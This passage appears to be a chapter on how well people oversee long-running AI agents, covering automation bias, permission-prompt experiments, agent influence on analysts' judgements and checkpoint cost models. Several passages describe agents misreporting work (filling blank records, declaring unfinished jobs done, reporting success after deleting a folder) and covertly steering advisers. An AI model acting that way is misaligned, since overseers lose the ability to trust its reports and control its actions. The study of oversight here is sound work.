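Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one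 adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline in detection, but conditions at the centres also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply had a good few months beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

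On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only half of the loss. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain it at least as easily, since that would lower detection on days with and without AI.

It would also be surprising if doctors with nearly three decades' practice lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be a change of habit, which might be quicker to reverse. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel or judging what they find. Van de Sande and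 colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong, for example by scheduling regular work without it. In reply, three of the study's researchers say their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and call for proper trials.

Other evidence suggests that skill doesn't always decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Their unassisted detection didn't decline, and the doctors who started out good at it improved. Developers of the AI system were on the research team, so the results call for some caution. The editorial says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all the doctors in the Polish study were experienced. *Augmentation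 or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. For now, that study is a warning that skill might decline quickly, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much.

### Taking over from an agent

None of this research had anyone take over hours of work from a language model, and the large part of it that concerns time pressure doesn't apply. A pilot may have seconds to respond when the autopilot disconnects, while the billing engineer usually has as long as she likes because the harness can wait. She also doesn't need steady hands or quick reactions. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, so the engineer may do much better than a pilot or a plant operator would.

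Bainbridge distinguished between processes that an operator can simply shut down and those, like an aircraft in flight, that the operator has to keep stable. A switch-over between billing systems is of the second kind if the agent stops halfway, with some customers in each system and invoices due at five.

Her main difficulty is finding out what has happened. A plant operator who arrived half an hour early was looking at a live process whose layout he already knew, but the engineer has to reconstruct six hours of the agent's decisions. By three o'clock the log may contain 300 actions, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take her two and a half hours. The log shows what the agent did, but it may not show which alternatives the agent considered or why it rejected them. If the agent passed part of the work to other agents, she will have several logs to read.

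She has some advantages over the plant operator. The harness can keep a complete record for her to search. She can query both databases, restore a copy from the backups if they still exist, and rerun a doubtful step to see what it does, whereas the operator can't rerun what happened in a reactor. With enough time, she might understand the 40 accounts as well as if she had moved them herself. But that could take much of the time the agent was meant to save, and a manager who wants the invoices out by five may not give her that long.

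An agent can also fail while appearing to succeed, whereas in the experiments that measured taking over, the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until they grow too large to correct, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent's persistence makes it useful but can hide faults in the same way. If the totals don't match, it might create blank records for the missing customers and carry on. When it later stops to ask about 40 accounts, the cause may be a decision it made at ten in the morning, which it won't mention.

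An agent that stops only when it is stuck also hands over an unrepresentative part of the work. The engineer sees only the 40 accounts the agent couldn't match, not the thousands that matched easily and would have taught her how the old system recorded names and dates. As agents improve, those cases will become rarer and harder. She would at least stay familiar with the billing system if the agent got stuck every week, but she may have to relearn it each time if that happens only once a year.

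## Complacency and automation bias at the check-in

An agent that stops because it is stuck gives the engineer a clear sign that something needs her attention. Most check-ins give no such sign. At action 301, the agent might ask to delete 60 customer records it has classed as duplicates, in the same format as the 300 harmless requests before it. If six of those records are not duplicates, she has to notice the error for the check-in to prevent their deletion.

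She may approve the request without reading it properly because the first 300 were fine. This is complacency, which means checking a machine's work less than its failures warrant because it usually works. She may also show automation bias, which means going along with a machine's suggestion instead of weighing the evidence oneself. For example, she may open a few of the records, read the agent's note that each shares a surname and telephone number with an older record, and agree. If she had compared the records before reading the note, she might have seen that one pair belonged to a father and son who run separate businesses from the same house.

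The log records the same approval whether the reviewer skipped the prompt or read it and deferred to the agent, but the difference matters for improving the check-in. Fewer prompts might get her to read each one, but they wouldn't stop her from adopting the agent's view of what she reads. She might also compare all the records carefully and still get it wrong because she doesn't know the customers. Experiments don't always separate this ordinary lack of knowledge from complacency or bias.

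### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Volunteers who weren't pilots used a simple flight simulator, where they kept a drifting marker on target, moved fuel between tanks, and watched engine gauges for faults. A program dealt with most of the faults, so the volunteers only had to catch the ones it missed.

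The researchers varied how dependable the program was. For some volunteers, it caught a constant share of faults, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with a constant program noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, while those with a changing program noticed about 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught the faults the program missed very efficiently, whether or not the program's performance was constant. They watched the gauges badly when they had two other tasks and the program's steady performance gave them no reason to check it.

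The volunteers' attention seems to have depended more on how steady the program was than on how much it missed. Those with the changing program had the same three jobs as those with the constant one and, averaged over the two constant rates, about the same number of faults to catch. On its own, 33% isn't obviously too low, because someone with three jobs ought to look less often at the one that mostly takes care of itself, and how much checking a machine's failures "warrant" depends on how much harm a miss does.

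The billing engineer is worse off on both counts. She has other work, including a meeting at two, and for the first six hours the agent's record will probably look steadier than the simulator program's ever did. Even the better program missed two faults every ten minutes, which regularly reminded the volunteers that it was fallible, whereas she might see no mistakes before the one that matters.

### How attention connects the two failures

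Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency mostly in people monitoring equipment and automation bias mostly in people taking a machine's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A complacent person attends to something else, while a biased person treats the machine's suggestion as a reason to stop looking for evidence, or looks at the evidence without taking it in and can miss a line that contradicts the advice even with the right record open on the screen.

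Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, she follows the machine's wrong advice. If the agent's daily report flags 12 doubtful accounts and the engineer never looks at a thirteenth, she makes an error of omission, which is hard to distinguish from complacency. She makes an error of commission if she approves the merger of the father and son.

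The account also explains why both failures tend to grow. Each unread approval that turns out well makes the next one seem safer, and people learn how much they can skip. Nothing corrects this until something goes wrong. Even then, if the problem is a deleted record that nobody asks about for a month, she may not connect it with the approval.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias, which can affect teams too. Their conclusion can only cover the kinds of training people had tried by 2010. An example in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, also suggests that skill doesn't guarantee protection. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid, the six most skilled detected significantly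 fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid than without it.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 a much larger experiment tested people on permission prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

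The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that classifies each action before the harness runs it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

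Requiring a person's approval as well as the software's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the software let through, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. So the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's refusal rate stayed flat. At one prompt every 72 seconds, the billing engineer would reach her fiftieth prompt within the first hour, seven hours before the request to erase the backups.

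### Testing the result

Complacency fits the fall from 17% to 5% well, but it can't explain why the figure started so low. The testers were already approving more than four in five dangerous commands after seeing only a few prompts, before they had much of a track record to rely on. They may have brought the habit from their own work. Some may not have known the command was dangerous, and others may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a paid study could do any harm.

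The experiment's biggest weakness is that the testers may have read requests less carefully than engineers would at work. An engineer whose own company's accounts are at stake has far more reason to read a deletion request than a tester whose pay doesn't depend on it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment can't show which influence was stronger.

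Part of the decline could be a selection effect. A tester who immediately approves every prompt gets through 50 prompts faster than one who reads them, so the late group may have contained more testers who would have missed the command at any point. Placing the dangerous prompt at random within a fixed number of prompts would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the prompt or how many testers were in each group.

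Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment to support making automated approval the default for most subscribers. That doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but the article omits how often the software blocked *harmless* commands in the same test, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", the kind such a classifier is built to catch, whereas only someone who knows the customers would recognize the danger in a request to delete 60 records, six of which are real customers.

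Some evidence from real projects points the same way. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose their own setting, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use.

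The exact figure of 13.6% probably won't carry over to an engineer doing her own company's work, but the broader finding is much more likely to. Most people in a stream of routine prompts approved a command they should have refused, and a rule requiring their approval did little to stop it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment if, unlike in the experiment, such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows in advance that the change matters.

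### How little an approval rate shows

The same article reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and cites this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the figure can't establish it, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user refuses nine of the ten, along with 21 harmless ones because she would rather do those steps another way, so she approves 97% of the prompts. A careless user who approves all ten dangerous prompts and refuses 30 harmless ones by whim or by accident has the same approval rate.

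In general, if d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that she refuses anyway, then

approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

When d is small, c hardly affects the approval rate. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a user who went from catching 13.6% of dangerous requests to catching all of them would lower her approval rate by less than one percentage point. The rate depends almost entirely on how often people reject harmless requests. To find out whether the engineer is really checking, a manager has to measure c directly, as the testers' experiment did.

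### Why people reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic thinks this is because people scrutinise plans more. That seems plausible, because a plan arrives before the work starts, takes a few minutes to read, and deals with matters on which the user has opinions.

But a plan also gives people more to object to. If they had a 3% chance of disliking each step, independently of the others, they would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is 0.39. So the gap could arise even if people took no extra care over each step. People also often reject a plan simply to ask for a change, as when they send back a draft. Neither figure measures how many bad plans or bad commands people catch.

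Even so, the 39% figure rules out the simplest kind of complacency for many plans, because people who always press "approve" never reject anything. Plan approval is more vulnerable to automation bias. The engineer may read every line of a plan for the billing records and send it back twice with sensible corrections, but never ask whether matching customers by telephone number is the right method, because the agent proposed it and it sounded reasonable.

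### An agent with a random opinion

This kind of influence is hard to detect in ordinary work. If the engineer and the agent both favour matching by telephone number, she may have followed the agent or reached the same view on her own. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) by choosing the agent's opinion at random.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to help them evaluate a farm advisory service for a fictional cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all members or discontinue it, and had decided that the service should raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to make four choices to reach an answer, and the paper lists the options.

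| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Equally | By production |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, and each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the agent's instructions, which were to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing or concealing anything, and to switch if the data clearly went against it.

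Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A coin flip decided which option that was. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% did when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, then 72% of the decisions would have gone whichever way the agent leaned, and analysts would have made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent on half of those by chance.

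新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, breaks the 86% figure down by decision. Agreement with the agent ranged from 81% on which farms to assess to 92% on how to measure productivity. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. When the agent objected to two of the plan's choices, the analyst told it to go ahead with its own recommendation.

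Such reversals were uncommon because most analysts had not stated a view to reverse. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that the agent spoke first on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It compares this to anchoring, the tendency of later numbers or proposals in a discussion to stay close to the first.

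### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They recalled most of the decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

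The 15% may be less worrying than it sounds. The questionnaire asked participants why they had picked one option over another, and someone persuaded by a good argument can honestly repeat it without mentioning where it came from. But the omission still matters to a manager who reads the explanation as evidence of a second opinion. The Transmitter describes a similar result from an experiment in which researchers altered the list prices of houses. The false price influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted its influence and the estate agents largely denied it.

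People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of how well they check. The engineer could sign a sincere, well-argued explanation of why the company should merge the 60 records, and no reader could tell whether she had started from the records or from the agent's note.

### The final recommendation

The agent's influence on the last step was weaker. For each analyst, another coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending the service or discontinuing it. 54% of analysts recommended extension when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, and put that effect at 23 points (p = 0.11). With only 50 people, neither result can distinguish a moderate influence from none.

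This is not reassuring, because analysts had little left to decide when they reached the recommendation. They already had an estimate, and the board had set a threshold. Any room for judgement was in the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

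This complicates any rule that reserves the final decision for a person. In the billing job, the company might let the agent do everything except switch customers to the new system, and ask the engineer to approve that step. She would see that the totals agree and approve, but they agree partly because of what the agent decided to count as a duplicate at ten in the morning.

### Were the analysts wrong to go along?

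The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops people from choosing a favourable analysis once they know the results, but KIberblick notes that they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly threatens the main finding, because even if all 17 had followed the agent on every decision, the other 33 would have had to follow it on about 79% of theirs to produce the overall figure. The late registration gives more reason for caution about the smaller effects, which were already uncertain.

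A stronger objection is that the analysts acted reasonably. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and they accepted a good case, honestly argued by the agent, for one of two defensible options. On this view, the trial found persuasion, and calling it automation bias assumes a mistake that nobody has demonstrated. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

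That is a fair defence of the analysts, but it doesn't make the check-in an effective safeguard. A second opinion is useful because it might have differed from the first. If nearly three-quarters of the decisions would have followed the agent's recommendation whatever it was, the analyst's approval rules out little except shockingly bad proposals, and a reader of the report learns hardly more from it than from the recommendation itself.

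Real agents also favour some options without being randomly assigned opinions. When the researchers assigned an agent none, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. If ten companies used the same model, an engineer at each might approve matching customers by telephone number, and this would look like ten independent judgements.

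The trial couldn't show whether people would also accept worse options, since it offered none. A September 2026 experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues included worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated four options for an ordinary decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly promoted an option that wasn't the best. They raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, and in the financial decisions 79% to 87% of people still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public, and these advisers were built to mislead them. An expert checking an honest agent should do better, though the analysts' trial doesn't measure how much better.

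### Expertise, and working without the agent

IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how far the analysts in the trial followed the agent. A sample of 50 could easily miss a modest effect, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. Expertise did matter in another study from the same month, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

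The two studies are consistent if expertise helps mainly when there is an error to find. An expert can recognise what is wrong with an invalid solution, but experience offers less protection in a choice between two defensible measures of productivity, because neither contains an error to recognise. The samples are too small to settle this, but it would explain why a database engineer might reliably catch a broken conversion script and still adopt the agent's idea of what a duplicate is.

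Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without AI, and they did worse than the 50 who used the agent. Six of the 11 made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in errors, so the results don't suggest that the analysts would have been better off alone. But people chose their own group, so the 11 may have differed in skill or in how they liked to work. The comparison also can't separate what the analysts contributed from what the agent would have got right by itself.

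Taken at face value, the figures show far fewer outright errors, but judgement calls that follow the agent's defaults. Many companies would accept that trade-off, though it looks worse if people are there specifically to make those calls.

### Which check-ins each failure damages

Complacency does the most harm to permission prompts and interruption. An inattentive engineer must still press a key to answer a prompt, but with interruption, her inattention has the same effect as consent. Interruption is also the check-in most like the 1993 simulator, where people had to notice a failure without an alert while busy with other tasks.

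Automation bias does the most harm when people approve an agent's plan or answer a question it has chosen to ask. These check-ins are infrequent and obviously matter, so people read them, but each one comes with the agent's analysis attached. The engineer whom Claude asked about its pipeline repair, for instance, may have heard only Claude's account of what was wrong. Review of finished work suffers from both complacency and automation bias. A reviewer facing 400 changes will skim, and KIberblick points out that if she looks only for errors, she will miss a one-sided judgement call, because nothing about it is incorrect.

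Longer tasks very probably make complacency worse, at least when they involve more prompts. The testers' decline supports this, as does the gap in the simulator, which took 20 minutes to appear, though neither experiment followed people for anything close to an eight-hour day. Better agents should also make complacency worse, because people have more reason to stop checking when an agent goes longer without a visible mistake.

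There is less evidence on how task length affects automation bias. The analysts' task took about an hour, and nobody has repeated the trial with a job that lasts a day. There is still good reason to expect a stronger effect in longer jobs. The analysts had the data in front of them and faced four choices identified beforehand. By hour six of the billing job, the engineer may know the data only through the agent's summaries, and the agent will have settled dozens of such choices without presenting them as choices.

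Each failure also limits the remedy for the other. The company can reduce complacency by cutting 400 prompts to five, so that each is unusual enough for her to read. But each of the five then depends on about 80 actions she hasn't seen, so she has to rely more on the agent's account of them.

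## How often it pays to check a long task

The number of check-ins that costs the company least may lie somewhere between five and 400. A simple cost model can show what that number depends on. Its figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Approving all 400 actions at 15 seconds each would take 100 minutes of the engineer's attention, about a fifth of the eight-hour day. The harness also has to wait for each answer. If she took two minutes on average to notice a prompt, the waiting would add more than 13 hours to an eight-hour job.

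### The best interval

Suppose she instead reviews the agent's work at regular intervals. Let C be the hours of work one check takes, r the errors the agent makes per hour, and t the hours between checks. Assume for now that a check finds every error, and that any work the agent does between an error and the next check is useless.

She makes 1/t checks an hour, which cost C/t. An error can fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it spoils half of it, and r errors an hour waste rt/2. The total cost per hour is

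C/t + rt/2

Short intervals make the first term large and long ones the second. Setting the derivative, −C/t² + r/2, to zero gives the best interval:

t = √(2C/r)

If a check takes six minutes (C = 0.1) and the agent makes an error every five hours (r = 0.2), she should check once an hour. The checks then take six minutes of each hour, and errors waste another six on average. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval, so she can adjust without knowing r. If errors waste more time than the checks take, she should check more often.

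If errors become four times rarer, the best interval between checks doubles to two hours, and the total time lost to checks and errors halves. But companies will probably give a more reliable agent longer jobs. A job four times as long would need 16 checks instead of eight, though they would take up 5% of the running time instead of 10%.

C is easy to misjudge. If an hour of the engineer's time is worth four hours of the agent's, her six minutes count as 0.4 hours, and the best interval doubles. C should include only the fixed time each interruption takes, such as opening the log and recalling where the job stood. It should leave out the time she spends reading individual actions, which is the same however she groups them. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the time a check takes is proportional to the work it covers, it is best to check every step.

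### Young's rule

Young derived this formula in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, for computer jobs that might crash. Operators periodically saved a job's state so they could restart it from the last save. In that setting, C is the time a save takes, and 1/r is the average time between failures. At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

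Engineers still use the rule. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to training a language model on 504 processors, with an average of 56 hours between failures. In one phase the engineers saved their progress every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the best interval, and lost 1.82% of their time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%. The difference was small because the time lost changes little near the best interval. The billing engineer could misjudge the error rate by a factor of four, choose an interval twice or half as long as it should be, and lose only a quarter more time to checking and redoing work than necessary.

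People notice a crash at once, and it destroys the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's mistake may go unnoticed and spoil the work done after it. Both lose half an interval of work on average, but for a mistake this holds only if the engineer can find where it happened and keep everything before that point. If she has to throw away the whole interval, the 2 drops out of the formula. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) explains this for silent errors in supercomputers. The best interval becomes √(C/r), or 42 minutes, and the total loss from checking and mistakes rises from 0.2 to 0.28. She could avoid that increase with a log that let her find the first mistake and undo only what followed.

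Zhao and colleagues tested the version that discards the whole interval on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which the model got about 5% of steps wrong. They set three different prices for a check, and at each price the interval they had predicted would be cheapest (4, 8 or 16 steps) was the cheapest they measured. But a program did the checking and never missed an error, whereas the engineer may miss some.

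The formula also assumes that errors are rare between checks. This holds with one check an hour and r = 0.2, when the chance of two or more errors between checks is under 2%. It fails if she checks only once, after eight hours. The formula then predicts 6.4 hours of waste, but the true average is about four hours, because a second error can't spoil work that the first has already spoiled.

### When checks miss errors

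Now let a check catch an existing error only with probability d. The error waits half an interval for the first check, and then on average another 1/d − 1 intervals for the check that catches it. The cost per hour becomes

C/t + rt(1/d − 1/2)

and the best interval is √(C / (r(1/d − 1/2))). The table keeps C at 0.1 and r at 0.2.

| Chance of catching an error (d) | Best interval | Checks in eight hours | Cost per hour of work |
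|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 8 | 0.20 hours |
| 0.5 | 35 minutes | 14 | 0.35 hours |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 24 | 0.60 hours |

In the last row, the engineer spends 2.4 hours of the day on checks and loses another 2.4 to errors. A d of 0.2 isn't especially pessimistic, given that Anthropic's testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

An engineer who follows this table can get stuck in a feedback loop. Because she misses errors, the formula gives a higher checking frequency. More frequent checks become more routine, so she is less attentive during each one and d falls. With a lower d, the formula gives an even higher frequency.

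Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a similar problem with approvals. The simulated reviewer judges a set number of requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests and a list of 125 actions, the best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when she was sent everything. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured in real reviewers. The testers' falling refusal rate suggests that reviewers do become less reliable as requests accumulate, but it doesn't confirm the simulation's numbers.

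A better solution is to make each check more thorough. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues rate an error-detection method by dividing d/(2 − d) by the time the method takes, where d is the share of errors it catches. The value of d/(2 − d) is 1 for a perfect check, 1/3 for one that catches half the errors, and 1/9 for one that catches a fifth. By the same ratio, a check that catches half the errors justifies three times as much of the engineer's time as one that catches a fifth. One 18-minute review an hour that catches half the errors therefore does as well as three six-minute reviews that each catch a fifth. The total time is the same, but she is interrupted a third as often and is less likely to start approving by habit.

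By the same arithmetic, a 40-second glance that catches a fifth of errors is as good as a perfect six-minute review if she glances about every seven minutes. That seems unlikely for a person, because it assumes that every glance has an independent chance of catching the error and that she is still looking properly at the seventieth.

### Before an action nobody can undo

So far an error has cost only wasted hours. That is a reasonable price for a faulty conversion script, but not for erasing the only backups. For an irreversible action, let q be the chance that it is harmful and H the cost of the harm. A check beforehand prevents harm worth dqH on average, so it pays if

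dqH > cost of the check

Suppose wrongly erasing the backups would cost $1 million, the chance that erasing them is a mistake is one in 1,000, and a check costs $10 (six minutes at $100 an hour). A perfect check would save $1,000 on average, and one that catches only a fifth of mistakes would save $200. The check is worth making as long as it catches more than 1% of mistakes.

By contrast, a prompt before deleting a temporary file costs more than it saves. If a mistake is just as unlikely and costs $5 of rework, a perfect check saves half a cent on average, while even a 15-second prompt costs about 42 cents of the engineer's time. If all 395 reversible actions were like this one, prompting for them would cost about $165 and prevent at most $2 of harm.

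This test doesn't depend on task length, so the check on the backups is worth as much in a job of 4,000 actions as in one of 400. A better agent lowers q, but with d at 0.2 the check is worth making until q falls below one in 20,000. To be 95% confident that q was that low, the company would need to see about 60,000 similar actions in a row without a mistake, far more than it could observe for an action as rare as erasing backups.

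A task's length can still change the numbers used in the test. By the seventh hour the engineer may be less attentive, which lowers d, and the agent may be working from a summary, which raises q. The cost of the check should include any delay while the agent waits for her to come out of a meeting. H also depends on whether the company counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

Someone has to identify these actions before the agent reaches them. In the agent system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, the developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is labelled "never", so it runs without approval. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the user must approve it. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a language model decides whether to ask the user. Approximating the test this way takes little effort, but the labels ignore H, so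 uploading a holiday photo needs approval just as uploading the customer list does.

Letting the agent decide when to ask is riskier. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a task that began with archiving one file grew to include an instruction to permanently delete everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction without asking for confirmation and reported success.

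### What the formulas leave out

The first formula assumes that each hour an error goes unnoticed wastes one hour of work. Some errors get worse faster than that. A date converted wrongly at hour two can spread into the invoices, the account totals and the customer e-mails, each of which needs its own repair. If the damage grows with the square of the time before anyone notices, the best interval depends on a cube root. For an agent that makes errors a quarter as often, the best interval is then only 1.6 times as long, instead of twice as long.

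Other errors look like success. One typical failure of long-running agents, according to Chen and colleagues, is declaring a half-finished job done. If the agent has filled in blank records so that the totals agree, an engineer who compares totals won't catch it, however often she checks. Saved copies may not help her either. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, point out that a saved copy can also contain an error nobody has noticed. If the dates went wrong at ten, the copy saved at noon will have the wrong dates too.

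The formulas also treat every check as independent. Five independent checks with d = 0.2 would catch 67% of errors. If the engineer misses an error because she has accepted the agent's idea of a duplicate, she will probably miss it all five times. A second reviewer who has read the same explanation from the agent may add very little, but calling three of the supposed duplicate customers could show whether they really are duplicates.

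Errors also occur unevenly. Young remarked that failures tend to cluster, because people believe they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. An engineer who knows that matching customers is the hard part should check the work at that step, even if her next hourly check isn't due for 40 minutes.

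### Published models of when to ask

The closest published model lets the chance of error differ from step to step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for all of this and works backwards from the end of the task to find where to check so that the total is lowest.

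They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of eight to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. With checks at the calculated points, the average time was 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the calculated checks. Nearly all the gain came from errors early in the task, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower. This fits the simple formula, since an early error can spoil more of the work.

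The experiment's conditions made it easy to stay attentive, though. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and a session lasted about 15 minutes, so nobody had time to get used to an agent that was nearly always right. The model also assumes that people recognise a wrong result, although the first eight people missed an existing error in five of their 40 trials. Lost time is the only harm it includes. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as future work, and the separate test for irreversible actions applies here.

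*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent missing some information can search for it, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. The model separately penalizes interrupting the person, the time she spends answering, and delay. In the model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. When the billing agent finds 212 customers missing, it might do best to ask the engineer at once whether someone removed them on purpose, and convert the invoice templates in the meantime. A company that judged its agents by how few questions they asked would discourage them from asking early.

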